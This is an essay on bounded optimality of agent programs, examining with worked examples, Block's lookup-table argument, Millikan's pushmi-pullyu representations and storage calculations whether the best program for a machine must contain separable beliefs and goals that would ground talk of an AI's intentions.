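# Whether bounded optimality of agent programs leaves any room for attributing intentions

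## Bounded optimality, intent alignment and the argument against intentions

Bounded optimality is a standard for judging artificial agents that have limited time and memory. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program on the same machine would get better results, on average, in the environments its designer has chosen. Computer scientists developed the idea in the 1980s and 1990s as a replacement for perfect rationality, the older ideal of an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility. No physical machine can meet that ideal outside very simple settings, because working out the best action takes time and the world changes in the meantime.

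Bounded optimality concerns only how well a program performs on its machine, so it leaves open whether the best program has beliefs, goals or plans. People concerned with AI safety, however, often talk about what a system intends. By one well-known definition, an AI is aligned with a person when it is *trying* to do what that person wants, which sounds like a claim about what happens inside the system. If the best program a machine can run need not contain anything like a goal, what would make it true that the program is trying to do one thing and not another? And if it behaves as well as the hardware allows, does the answer matter?

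### Programs, machines and scores

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian, gives the exact definitions. It first describes the agent from the outside, as something that receives a percept and emits an action at each tick of a clock. The *agent function* maps every possible history of percepts so far to an action, which may be a null action if the agent is still working something out. This function is an abstract object, like an endless table pairing percept histories with actions, and has no speed, memory or working parts.

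An *environment* E is a set of states with a starting state and two rules. One rule maps the current state and the agent's action to the next state. The other maps the state to the agent's percept, which may reveal only part of that state. An agent function f in an environment E produces a history of states, which Russell and Subramanian write as effects(f, E).

An *architecture*, or machine, M is a fixed interpreter. In one tick it takes a program, the program's current internal state and the latest percept, executes a finite number of instructions, and returns a new internal state and an action. An *agent program* l is any program that M can run. Running l on M against every possible percept history produces an agent function, Agent(l, M). Because computation takes time, the action at a given tick may be a response to a much earlier percept.

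An agent function is *feasible* for M if some program on M produces it. Every program produces some agent function, but most agent functions are not feasible for M. Feasibility is much stricter than computability because the program must produce the right output at the right time step, not just eventually.

Last comes the *score*, a utility function U that assigns a number to each history of states. The value of a program on a machine in an environment is the score of the history it brings about:

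V(l, M, E) = U(effects(Agent(l, M), E))

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The program and machine fix a behaviour, the behaviour and environment fix a history, and the history has a score. If the designer has a whole class **E** of possible environments in mind, with a probability p(E) for each, the value of the program is the expected score:

V(l, M, **E**) = Σ p(E) · V(l, M, E)

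The bounded-optimal program is the one that makes this number as large as possible:

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), over all programs l that M can run

Which program is best depends on the hardware, how performance is scored and how probable each environment is. Suppose one program scores 10 in common conditions and 0 in rare ones, while a more cautious program scores 8 in both. If common conditions have probability 0.9, the first program has the higher expected score, 9 to 8. If they have probability 0.7, the cautious program has the higher expected score, 8 to 7, even though the programs and the machine are the same.

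Russell and Subramanian deliberately left beliefs, goals and plans out of their definitions. They describe the score as "external to the agent and its environment" and use it to define the problem the designer has to solve. Some designs may represent the score explicitly, but they write that this is "by no means required". They judge an agent first by its actions, and leave open what happens inside it or whether it thinks at all. One reason is that this treats planning and reasoning as means to finding the right action. They also wanted to accommodate colleagues such as the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who held that systems could do the right thing without such faculties. They cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who had looked for the best decision procedure for PhD admissions in a philosophy department, and agree with him that the best procedure "may be neither elegant nor illuminating".

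They call this an *initial* refusal to constrain the inside of the agent. It is a choice about where to begin, and it doesn't imply that the inside never matters.

### Chess under a clock

Chess under tournament rules illustrates perfect rationality, the standard that bounded optimality replaces. A *perfectly rational* player makes every move so as to maximise its expected points against the opposition. Such a player can be defined as the agent function with the highest V among all agent functions, feasible or not. But Russell and Subramanian argue that no program on an ordinary personal computer can play this way, because the calculation takes time and the game is timed.

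AI researchers had mostly settled for *calculative rationality*. A program has this property if it eventually returns what would have been the right choice when it began to deliberate. A chess program that searches the game tree to the end qualifies, even though it may take 10^50 times too long and will keep searching after it has lost on time.

*Metalevel rationality* takes into account the resources that thinking uses. The statistician I. J. Good, who called it type II rationality, suggested chess as an application. With a time limit on each move, a metalevel-rational player examines exactly those continuations that lead to the best choice it could have reached within the limit. But selecting those continuations also takes time, and is often harder than choosing the move.

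*Bounded optimality* avoids the regress by optimising the program, judged over all the games it will play, instead of each move or the reasoning before it. Russell and Subramanian imagine a computer with 8 megabytes of program memory. That is 2^26 bits, about 67 million, so the memory can hold any one of 2^(2^26) different programs, of which a far smaller number play legal chess. One or more of these must have the best expected performance under tournament conditions, even though no program can play perfectly on that machine. Russell and Subramanian are "not yet ready to announce" which program is best.

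More than one program may well be boundedly optimal. In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell (2017) describes one program, or a small class of equivalent ones, that does better than all the others. He also argues, in a point that bears directly on intentions, that the notion of a rational *action* makes no sense for a bounded system, because it amounts to asking what to do when you can't calculate what to do. One can only ask which configuration would do best on average.

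People usually explain behaviour one action at a time. For example, they say that someone took an umbrella because she thought it would rain and wanted to stay dry. Bounded optimality justifies only the program as a whole, not its individual moves. A bounded-optimal chess program can blunder, and the only justification for that move may be that every program that avoids it does worse elsewhere.

People are in the same position. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* gives an example from the philosopher Christopher Cherniak. Someone checking just 140 logically independent beliefs for consistency would face about 1.4 × 10^42 cases (2^140, one for each way of making the beliefs true or false), and a very fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years to get through them. Yet nobody concludes from this that people have no beliefs. Falling short of perfect rationality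 is not enough to rule out a mind, so the argument against intentions has to rest on something more specific.

### An older version, with reasoning built in

The term "bounded optimality" comes from a 1987 paper by the computer scientist Eric Horvitz. It is easy to confuse with "bounded rationality", which Herbert Simon introduced in 1957 in his attack on the all-calculating agent of neoclassical economics, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. Simon's designs typically stop at a solution that is good enough, whereas Horvitz wanted the best solution possible within the limits. In a later note, *Bounded optimality*, he adds that different sets of constraints on a system define different classes of bounded optimality.

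Horvitz's version differs from the 1995 one. It concerns systems that hold probabilities and utilities explicitly and decide how long to keep reasoning, for instance when advising a physician on a diagnosis. *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* splits the value of a computation in two. The object-related value is the worth of the best action the result makes available. The inference-related value is the loss from the computing itself, including the delay to the physician's decision and the physician's inability to understand the machine's rationale. So a system could be rated lower for being opaque even when its advice was right.

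He warned that bounded optimality may not be well defined in every context, partly because it is hard to probe a belief without changing it, and partly because a decision about how to reason may depend on further reasoning at any higher level. Confirming that a system is bounded-optimal could also use up the time it was supposed to save. Russell and Subramanian leave the optimising to the designer and build no reasoner into their definition, so it makes no reference to beliefs or goals. Russell has continued to support the idea. In a 2016 update he again preferred it to the rival definitions because he judged it closer to what people informally mean by intelligence.

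### What it means to be trying

In 2018, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed defining an AI as aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. This is now usually called *intent alignment*, and the operator is usually called the *principal*.

The definition covers an AI's motives but not whether it succeeds. Christiano's model is a human assistant who is doing their best. Such an assistant can misread an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, or even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one, and still be aligned. Teaching the assistant more about the world improves their work but doesn't make them more aligned under this definition.

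Christiano also specified that he meant the phrase "what the principal wants" *de dicto* rather than *de re*. Suppose an AI buys apples for its principal because it believes she likes them, when in fact she prefers oranges. On the *de re* reading, the AI fails because it isn't aiming at oranges, the particular thing she wants. On the *de dicto* reading, it is aligned because it is trying to get whatever she wants and is only mistaken about what that is. It would also ask her which fruit she prefers if the matter seemed important enough to justify interrupting her.

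If the designer scores the same errand by awarding a point for each piece of fruit the principal likes, the AI that comes back with apples gets nothing. A crude program that buys oranges for everybody gets full marks, though it has never represented her wishes. So neither intent alignment nor a high score guarantees the other.

The example also shows that the *de dicto* reading assumes the AI's beliefs and goals are *separable*, meaning that either can change without the other, and behaviour changes to match. To call the purchase of apples an honest mistake, one has to find in the AI a belief (she likes apples) and a goal (get her what she wants), and suppose that correcting the belief would leave the goal unchanged and lead the AI to buy oranges instead. In a *fused* representation, a single internal state both registers how things are and directs the action. If a program has only a fused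 link from "principal present" to "buy apples", the distinction between meaning well and knowing the facts does not apply to it.

Christiano conceded that the definition was very imprecise, partly because it is unclear how to apply concepts such as intention, incentive or motive to an AI system. He did rule out inferring the system's motive from the objective that its training optimised. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to say that they are motivated to maximise it. Similarly, a program's *inner goal*, if it has one, may differ from the score.

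### The reduction argument

One can use these materials to build a five-step argument that talk of an AI's intentions adds nothing once we have the concept of bounded optimality.

1. Bounded optimality ranks agent programs by V, their expected score, and by nothing else.
2. V depends on a program only through its behaviour on its machine.
3. So programs that behave alike rank alike, whatever is inside them.
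4. To attribute an intention to a program is to claim that something is inside it, namely a goal separable from its beliefs.
5. What a principal needs from an AI is the best behaviour that the hardware allows.

The conclusion is that once the designer has found the bounded-optimal program, asking whether it is also *trying* to do what its principal wants adds nothing. On this view, intent alignment reduces to a *behavioural standard*, a test only of what a system does or would do.

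Steps 1 to 3 are nearly true by definition. Step 1 states what the term means. Step 2 follows from the formula for V, in which the program appears only inside Agent(l, M), and step 3 follows. Suppose one chess program plays a simple endgame from a table of positions and replies, while another has a model of the board and a description of checkmate and searches for a way to reach it. If the two produce the same move at the same tick in every position, they have the same agent function and so the same V. Yet the search program contains something that looks very much like a goal. Replacing its description of checkmate with one of stalemate would make it play for stalemate, whereas changing any single entry in the table would not have that effect on the other program.

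Even here there is some room to resist, because step 2 depends on a score that covers only what happens in the environment. Under Horvitz's accounting, which penalises computing and opacity, two programs could recommend the same treatment at the same moment and still differ in value. *Resource-rational analysis*, a related approach in cognitive science, also penalises the use of cognitive resources in the agent's utility function. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) reports that some recent proposals on AI safety have adopted this approach. A defender of the reduction argument can answer that an electricity bill or a printed explanation is an outward effect like any other, and so belongs in the history that the designer scores. That answer preserves step 2 but requires a broader notion of behaviour.

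Step 3 is also weaker than it may sound, because it leaves open what the best programs contain. Programs that behave identically rank equally, but a real machine may be able to produce that behaviour in only a few ways. The endgame table needs memory and the search needs speed, so a computer with little memory may be unable to use the table, and a slow one may be unable to use the search. If hardware limits ruled out every program without separable goals, designers who cared only about V would still end up with machines that contain goals.

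Most of the philosophical dispute is over step 4, which critics attack from opposite sides. Some deny that attributing an intention is a claim about inner parts. On the *intentional stance*, attributing beliefs and desires to a system means predicting it by treating it as a rational agent, and the attribution is justified as long as the predictions are accurate. An intention is then a pattern in behaviour, so the table has one as much as the search does. Others accept that intentions are inner states but doubt that they are goals. They take an intention to be a commitment to a plan, which saves the agent from reconsidering what it has already decided and so might be useful to a machine short of time. The dispute is also partly empirical, since behaviour may reveal more about a system's internals than step 4 suggests. *General agents contain world models* (2025) defines its agents only by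 their competence at goals, without assuming that they are rational, and concludes that they contain world models.

Step 5 has a practical problem. V averages over environments that the designer chose in advance, using a score that the designer wrote. A principal has to live with the AI in whatever environment turns up, and may discover that the score left out something she cares about. Two programs that tie on V can still behave differently in a situation to which the designer gave no probability, and what each does there will depend on its internal workings. A defender of a behavioural standard can reply that this difference is also behavioural, and that the designer chose the class of environments badly. That is a fair reply, but it requires the designer to list beforehand every situation that could matter. A principal who hopes that her AI is trying to do what she wants usually hopes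 this will hold in situations nobody listed.

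## How the machine decides what kind of program is best

A real machine's speed and memory can determine whether designers choose a program with goals in it or one without, before anyone thinks about goals. Step 3 of the reduction argument, that programs which behave alike rank alike, would matter most if designers could usually choose freely between the two.

### Three procedures and a deadline

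The simplest agents that Russell and Subramanian analyse consist of decision procedures, each of which takes the situation as input and recommends an action. They treat each procedure as a black box described by two numbers. Its *quality* is the expected reward for carrying out its recommendation, and its *run time* is how long it takes to produce one. A program is a list of procedures that the machine runs in order. When the deadline arrives or the list runs out, the machine acts on the recommendation of the highest-quality procedure that has finished.

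Their example has three procedures. The first has a quality of 0.2 and takes 2 seconds, the second 0.5 and 5 seconds, the third 0.7 and 7 seconds. Suppose, going beyond their example, that the first is a reflex triggered by one feature of the scene. The second is a trained classifier, which sorts the scene into one of several kinds and gives the usual response to that kind. The third is a planner, which predicts the results of several actions and picks the one that best serves a stated goal.

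By their Theorem 1, when the deadline is known, it is enough to run the single procedure with the highest quality among those that can finish in time. With 3 seconds that is the reflex, because nothing else finishes. With 6 seconds it is the classifier, and with 8 it is the planner. The designer wants the same thing and grades the results the same way in all three cases, but she should install a program that deliberates about a goal only in the 8-second case.

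A faster machine has the same effect as a later deadline. If the deadline stays at 3 seconds and the machine's speed doubles, the classifier finishes in 2.5 seconds and replaces the reflex as the best program. If the machine is two and a half times as fast as the original, the planner finishes in 2.8 seconds and replaces the classifier.

The best program also depends on the form of the time pressure. Sometimes there is no deadline, but each second makes the result less valuable, as when a taxi waits with its meter running. The best program is then the procedure with the highest quality after subtracting a penalty for its run time. All three procedures happen to yield 0.1 of quality per second of run time, so the planner is best at any penalty below that rate. At 0.05 per second, for example, the planner scores 0.35, the classifier 0.25 and the reflex 0.10. Above 0.1 per second, every score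 is negative, and the reflex's is the closest to zero. The classifier, which was the right choice for a 6-second deadline, is never the single best choice under this kind of penalty.

Now suppose that the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds, and that the agent finds out only when it arrives. To get a program's expected score, multiply the quality of each recommendation by the chance that the deadline falls while it is the best one available, and add up the results. The classifier alone finishes at 5 seconds, so it has an answer ready half the time:

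0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

If the reflex runs first and the classifier second, the reflex finishes at 2 seconds and the classifier at 7. The deadline falls between those times with probability 0.5 and after them with probability 0.3:

(0.5 × 0.2) + (0.3 × 0.5) = 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25

The two programs tie for the best score of any arrangement of the three procedures, but they behave differently. If the deadline falls at 4 seconds, the two-part program has the reflex's answer and the classifier alone has none. If it falls at 6 seconds, the classifier alone has its better answer ready, while the two-part program is still working on it. Each advantage is worth 0.06 in expected score, so they cancel. The converse of step 3 is therefore false, because two programs can share first place and do different things.

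Adding the planner to the end of the two-part program also leaves the score at 0.25, the figure Russell and Subramanian calculate. The planner would start at 7 seconds and finish at 14, by which time the deadline has always passed. So a best program can contain a planner that has a goal but never chooses an action. Finding the goal inside this program would not explain which actions the program chooses.

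| Program | 3 s deadline | 6 s deadline | 8 s deadline | Deadline anywhere in 0–10 s | Same, on a machine twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflex | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Classifier | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Planner | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.455 |
| Reflex, then classifier | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Reflex, then planner | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.455 |

In the last column, every program that reaches the top score of 0.455 contains the planner, and no program without it scores above 0.375. Doubling the machine's speed has made the planner, which was useless before, necessary for the top score.

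Russell and Subramanian also simulated a more practical case, a machine that reads the zip code on each letter and routes the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. They had 40 neural networks to choose from, of which the slower ones were more accurate, and letters came at irregular intervals. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. Its performance also held up better when arrival times varied more. They concluded that a bounded agent should probably have several default behaviours of graded sophistication. In the mail sorter, though, a more sophisticated behaviour is just a slower network that reads digits more accurately, and none of the networks has to represent a letter reaching the person it was sent to.

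Limits on memory can also change the best behaviour. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected. Russell and Subramanian point out that defection is the only equilibrium when players with unlimited resources play a fixed number of rounds. They also cite a theorem by the game theorist Abraham Neyman, which shows that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists when the players are finite automata, simple machines with a fixed number of internal states, and the number of states is less than exponential in the number of rounds. Only the players' memory has changed, not their payoffs, though an observer might credit them with goodwill towards each other.

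### Block's table of answers

In all these cases the hardware selects among programs that act differently, whereas step 3 concerns programs that act the same way. The best-known example of two such systems that differ radically inside comes from the philosopher Ned Block. His *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) attacks the view that intelligence, by which he meant the possession of thought or reason, is just the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says.

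Block imagines a team of programmers with a very large grant, who list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. For consistency, they might write the replies that his Aunt Bertha would give. The machine only searches this list. When an interrogator types a sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types out the next line. When the interrogator answers, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on until the hour is up. Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it can reply sensibly to anything. If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun beforehand.

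He argues that the same method would work for a robot. If its sensors can distinguish only finitely many signals, programmers could in principle list every possible history of signals and store a movement for each. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it, a doctrine he calls *psychologism*.

Block was writing about intelligence, but his example also applies to intentions, as the chess endgame table does. Suppose Aunt Bertha spends the hour steering the conversation towards her nephew's failure to visit. A real aunt who did this would have an aim, but Block's table would earn the same score without one. A defender of the reduction argument can welcome this result.

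*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, disputes his description of the machine. It argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, accounts for its lack of intelligence. If that is right, the table and the aunt aren't behaviourally equivalent in the relevant sense, and the example doesn't support step 3.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, doubts that the table is mindless. He argues that nobody need have written it by hand. If cognitive scientists had a working computer model of a mind, a program could convert the model into a table automatically, much as software engineers speed up a program by working out its answers in advance. Anyone who grants mental states to the original model should then grant them to the optimised version too. McDermott concludes only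 that we can't dismiss the table's intelligence out of hand. Even so, his argument requires the conversion to preserve mental states as well as outputs. This is easy to accept when the optimisation stores the result of one sum, but much harder when all the thinking was done before the conversation began.

### Why no real machine can hold the table

A bounded-optimal program has to fit on its machine, and Block's table would be impossibly large even for a very modest agent. Suppose the agent receives 20 yes-or-no signals at each step and runs for ten steps. There are 2^20, or about a million, combinations of signals at each step, so there are 2^200, or about 1.6 × 10^60, possible histories over ten steps. If the agent has only two actions to choose from, the table needs one bit for each history. The computer in Russell and Subramanian's chess example had 2^26 bits of program memory, so it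 would take 2^174 of those computers to hold the table.

Conversation requires a much larger table. Block considers an estimate of 10^1500 strings for an hour's talk. McDermott restricts the judge mostly to common words, allows about 50 exchanges, and still gets a table with roughly 10^17,500 entries. The observable universe has a volume of only about 2 × 10^185 cubic Planck lengths, and a Planck length is far smaller than an atomic nucleus.

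In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber calculated how long a conversation a table of stored conversations could sustain. He assumes that people speak 200 words a minute and that each word carries 5 bits of information, or about 17 bits a second. Each extra bit doubles the number of conversations to store, so even a huge increase in storage adds little time. A store the size of the universe, with one bit in every cubic Planck length, would last about 37 seconds, and a universe ten times as wide would add only 0.6 seconds. The figure falls to about 27 seconds if we include the time signals take to cross the store. A store with a radius of one mile and a more reasonable density, a terabit per cubic centimetre, would run out after 5.6 seconds. Shieber concludes that the memorizing machine is no objection to the Turing test,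 in which a machine passes if a judge can't tell its conversation from a person's.

Block anticipated this sort of reply. He says that his machine only has to be logically possible, because the behaviourists he was attacking had made a claim about the concept of intelligence, and one conceivable counterexample refutes such a claim. That seems right, but a table that no machine could hold isn't a candidate for bounded optimality.

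Block's other answer is harder to rebut. Block points out that redefining intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly without exponentially growing resources already sets a condition on the system's internal processing, so anyone who adopts this definition has conceded psychologism. The reduction argument has a similar problem. Its defender can exclude the lookup table by pointing to limited memory, but must then admit that behaviour and hardware together reveal something about how the system works internally. For example, if a small computer talks sensibly for an hour, we know that it isn't looking up every reply.

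What the machine does instead depends on how its designers save space. Block suggests that it could get by with a fairly small set of stored conversations and a bag of tricks, like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's psychiatrist program, which responds to keywords. McDermott replies that developing tricks good enough to shrink the table to a usable size amounts to serious AI research. In one example, a judge says that his name is Pradeep and that he will ask about it later. An exhaustive table needs a separate branch for every possible name. A program can merge these branches by storing the name in a slot and consulting it when the question comes up. The slot holds a fact about the judge, and the program uses it whenever that fact matters, which is at least the beginning of something like a belief.

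### Compact programs without goals

A program with limited memory need not have beliefs and goals, because there are simpler ways to save space. The simplest is to ignore the past. A table with one entry for each combination of 20 current signals needs 2^20 bits, which is one sixty-fourth of the chess computer's memory. If the right action depends only on the current signals, no larger program can do better. Even when the past matters, a program loses little expected score by mishandling histories that rarely occur.

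An even smaller program could give each of the 20 signals a numerical weight, add up the weights of the signals that are on, and act if the total exceeds a threshold. These 21 numbers determine a response to each of the million or so combinations of signals. Unlike an arbitrary table, the program is compact and treats similar situations similarly. But each weight, like the link from "principal present" to "buy apples", fuses belief and goal, and is neither on its own.

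Block also imagines a computer that simulates a person by calculating the movements of every particle in his body. It solves the same equations repeatedly, so it can avoid the combinatorial explosion that makes the table infeasible, and it could control a robot that behaved exactly as the person would. Block thinks this computer isn't intelligent, because it only computes trajectories to mimic someone who thinks, though he admits that this claim would take some discussion. I think the weighted sum would be a more persuasive counterexample, since one could say that the simulated person has goals even if the simulator has none.

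Bounded optimality also doesn't take into account how hard a program is to find. A program can be the best for a machine even if the machine's designer never discovers it, or wouldn't understand it if she did. Russell and Subramanian expected the details of optimal designs to be "rather arcane". So limited memory rules out the exhaustive table, but it doesn't follow that a readable set of beliefs and goals must replace it.

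### When the hardware changes

If the best program is a reflex on one machine and a planner on a faster one, then what we can say about "the bounded-optimal program" depends on the machine. Similarly, a tennis player has no time to deliberate at the net but has weeks to choose which tournaments to enter. Upgrading the machine can change which program is best, but it doesn't alter what is inside a program that is already running. To infer a goal from a program's bounded optimality, one also has to know how fast the machine is, how much it can store and what deadlines it faces.

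Russell and Subramanian speculate that good designs would be more stable than the three-procedure example suggests. They mean programs that meet a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, which compares a program on a machine faster or larger by some constant factor with its rivals on the original machine. Such designs should stay much the same over fairly wide variations in speed, memory and the complexity of the environment, provided that the machine is neither too small nor too powerful. On a very small machine, a slight change in speed or size can change which design is best, while a very powerful machine can compute the ideal decision. If they are right about the range in between, a planner would usually remain a good design after a modest upgrade, and any description of the program that depended on its having a plan would usually still apply.

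They do show that one design can cope with many deadlines. The best program for a known deadline of 1 second does nothing, the best for 2 or 4 seconds runs the reflex, and the best for 8 seconds runs the planner. The combined program runs all four in order, so it runs the reflex twice. On a machine four times as fast, the reflex first finishes after half a second and the planner after 2.75 seconds. Whenever the deadline falls, this program has an answer at least as good as the original machine would have from running the reflex and then the classifier.

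The weaker standard also admits more programs. With the deadline anywhere between 0 and 10 seconds, the score to match is 0.25. The reflex alone can't reach it on any machine, because its quality is only 0.2. The classifier alone reaches it on the original machine, and the planner alone reaches it on one about 10% faster. Both qualify, so a designer who knew only that a program met the standard couldn't tell whether it planned.

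Agents that learn as they go may be even less stable. Russell and Subramanian warn that if such an agent's program is too small, it may have no settled best configuration and will have to keep rewriting itself as it becomes obsolete. An intention attributed to that agent one day might be gone the next, even if the machine and the score stayed the same.

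## When beliefs and goals are separate inside the best program

According to step 4 of the reduction argument, attributing an intention to a program means claiming that it contains a goal separable from its beliefs. Whether the best programs contain such goals is largely an engineering question. Depending on the task and the machine, a program may work better with its information about the world kept separate from its goals or with the two combined.

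### Changing one and leaving the other

Suppose a delivery robot stores a map of a town and the address of its next delivery. A technician changes only the address, and the robot uses its map to drive to the new one. She then restores the old address and marks a bridge on the map as closed. The robot now takes a different route to the old address, even if the real bridge is open.

This robot has separable beliefs and goals. In general, a program has them if it contains two states, b and g, and acts in each situation roughly as would best serve g if b were true. Replacing g with another goal g′ should then produce behaviour that serves g′ given the same b, and replacing b with b′ should produce behaviour that would serve g if b′ were true. The behaviour need only fit roughly, because a bounded program may plan badly, but the change has to carry over to many situations. The replacements should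 also combine, so that with ten maps and ten addresses, the technician can work out the route for any of the hundred pairs.

A program can pass half of this test. Suppose a second robot has no map, only ten lists of turns, one for each address. Switching lists sends it somewhere else, much as changing the address did for the first robot. But to account for the closed bridge, the technician has to write a detour into every list that uses it. A third robot has a map, but its code always plans a route to the depot. It responds correctly to the closed bridge but has no address for her to change. So separability comes in degrees, and a program can have something like goals without separate beliefs, or the reverse.

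The technician needs access to the program's internals, and each edit she makes produces a new program with its own agent function. The original program's V doesn't depend on how the edited versions behave, which is why the two chess endgame programs could tie.

### States that describe and direct at once

The simplest fused states are condition–action rules, such as "if the battery is low, go to the charger". When the condition is met, the program acts, with no step in between where a different goal could change what it does.

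The philosopher Ruth Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, gives a fuller account of such states. She starts with Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a grocery list, which can tell someone what to buy or record what she has bought. If a shopping list doesn't match the bag, the mistake is in the bag, but if a record doesn't match, the mistake is in the record. Millikan calls the first use directive and the second descriptive. She argues that some representations have both functions at once, and calls them pushmi-pullyu representations, after an animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories that faces both ways.

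One of Millikan's examples is the call a hen makes when it finds food. The call means both that there is food here and that the chicks should come and eat it. Millikan assumes that the chicks approach directly, without inferring what to do from a belief about where the food is and a desire to eat. She therefore considers such representations more primitive than beliefs and desires, not a combination of the two. An animal can use a pure description only if it can combine it with a goal, and a pure directive only if it can combine it with facts, so both require some capacity for inference.

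Millikan's discussion of bees shows why finding a map inside a program would not be enough to show that its beliefs are separate from its goals. There is evidence that a honeybee has a map of its surroundings in its head, and that another bee's dance makes it mark the location of nectar on that map. If the bee only ever uses the mark to fly to the nectar and collect it, Millikan counts the mark as a pushmi-pullyu representation, one that both describes and directs, even though it looks purely descriptive. To show that the mark was a separate belief, one would have to find other uses for it, such as avoiding the place when the bee has some other errand.

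Some philosophers have objected that Millikan's own theory of content makes every representation both descriptive and directive, since even a description is useful because it guides action. The intervention test largely avoids this dispute, because the technician can still check whether she can change a belief without changing the goal, even though the belief may exist only because it helps to guide action.

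Millikan also suggests that human intentions are probably pushmi-pullyu representations. Suppose a woman intends to catch the nine o'clock train. Her intention guides her to the station, and she also relies on it to know where she will be at ten, so she can plan around that. Millikan argues that it would be wasteful for the brain to store the same content again as a belief. If Millikan is right, an intention is a fused state, and step 4 is wrong to require a goal that is separate from every belief.

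It doesn't follow that a program made of condition–action rules has intentions. Millikan herself distinguishes the hen's call, which makes behaviour vary with the world, from an intention, which makes the agent's representation of its future vary with its goals. The traveller could have decided on another train, and she uses her decision in other parts of her planning. A defender of step 4 could therefore amend it to say that an intention requires goals that can vary and plans that use the intention. The delivery robot could meet that condition, but the battery rule could not.

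### How much room a model takes up

Whether the best program fuses beliefs and goals or separates them depends partly on storage. Suppose a program can face any of 1,000 situations, with 10 actions available in each. For a single goal, the designer can write a policy table with one action for each situation, which takes 1,000 entries. Alternatively, the designer can write a model of the world and a planner. If the world is deterministic, the model lists the next situation for each pair of situation and action, which takes 10,000 entries. The goal adds one more entry, for the situation to reach.

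Each further goal costs the fused program another table of 1,000 entries, but it costs the program with a model only one:

| Number of goals | Policy tables | Model and list of goals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10,001 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 10,010 |
| 11 | 11,000 | 10,011 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 10,100 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 11,000 |

For one goal, the fused program is about ten times smaller than the program with the model. The program with the model is smaller when there are 11 or more goals, and about ninety times smaller if every situation can be a goal.

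The exact crossing point depends on how one counts. An entry in a policy table specifies one of 10 actions and fits in 4 bits, whereas an entry in the model specifies one of 1,000 situations and needs 10. Counted in bits, the model becomes the smaller option only at 26 goals. If the planner's own code is included and takes as much space as 5,000 entries, the crossing point in the original count moves from 11 goals to 16. These corrections delay the crossing but don't prevent it, because the tables grow a thousand times faster than the list of goals.

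Under bounded optimality, saving memory matters only if it improves what the program can do. Suppose that 11 goals are equally likely and the machine has room for 20,000 entries. All the tables fit, so the model has no advantage. If the machine has room for only 10,500, tables for ten of the goals fit, and the program succeeds 10 times in 11, or about 91% of the time. The model and the list of goals would fit instead, leaving 489 entries for the planner. If that is enough and the planner always finishes, the program succeeds every time. If deadlines interrupt the planner one time in five, the program succeeds only 80% of the time, and the designer should install the tables and give up on the eleventh goal.

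The planner is slow because it may have to look at all 10,000 entries of the model to find a route, whereas a policy table takes a single lookup. A designer can combine the two. When a new goal arrives, the program works backwards from it through the model, fills in a policy table for that goal and then acts from the table. This program needs 1,000 more entries than the model and goals alone, and is smaller than a set of separate tables once there are at least 12 goals. It responds quickly except just after something changes. Its result on the intervention test is mixed. If the technician edits the model, the program's behaviour doesn't change until it recalculates its table, so for a while it acts on a belief it no longer holds.

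A more serious objection to the storage argument is that real worlds have patterns. On an open grid of 1,000 squares, one short rule ("move so as to reduce the distance to the target") works for every target, so the program needs neither a model of 10,000 entries nor a thousand policy tables. The rule passes the half of the test that concerns goals, because changing the target changes the route. But it contains no belief that the technician could edit to record a wall, because the code assumes that every move succeeds. So a large number of goals favors programs with a place for the current goal, but doesn't guarantee separate beliefs.

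Varying facts do more to favour programs that keep beliefs separate from goals. Suppose the world contains 20 bridges, each either open or closed, and the program's goal never changes. The bridges can be in 2^20 combinations, so a complete set of policy tables would need about a billion entries. A program with a model needs 10,000 entries and 20 yes-or-no records of the bridges. It would resemble the robot that always plans a route to the depot, with beliefs that can change and a goal built into its code.

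The best program tends to keep beliefs and goals separate when it has many goals or its goals change, provided that memory is tight and it has time to plan. It tends to fuse them when it has one fixed goal, as a letter-sorting machine does, especially if deadlines are short and the relevant facts seldom vary. A program may need many goals even if its designer grades it with a single score. For example, a household assistant can be scored on its owner's satisfaction over a year and still receive a different request every hour.

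### Recovering a model from choices

*General agents contain world models*, by Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind, presents a theorem about agents that can pursue many goals. The theorem challenges Rodney Brooks's argument that intelligent agents need no internal model because the world is its own best model.

The agent acts in a world with a finite number of states. When it takes action a in state s, the next state is s′ with a fixed probability, P. The agent can see the whole state, and it can get from any state to any other by some series of actions. Someone gives it a goal, such as reaching a certain state eventually, or reaching several states in order. A goal can also be to complete any one of several such sequences. The *depth* n of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

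The agent doesn't have to be perfect. It has a *failure rate* δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any agent could have. If the best possible chance is 80% and δ is 0.25, the agent must succeed at least 60% of the time.

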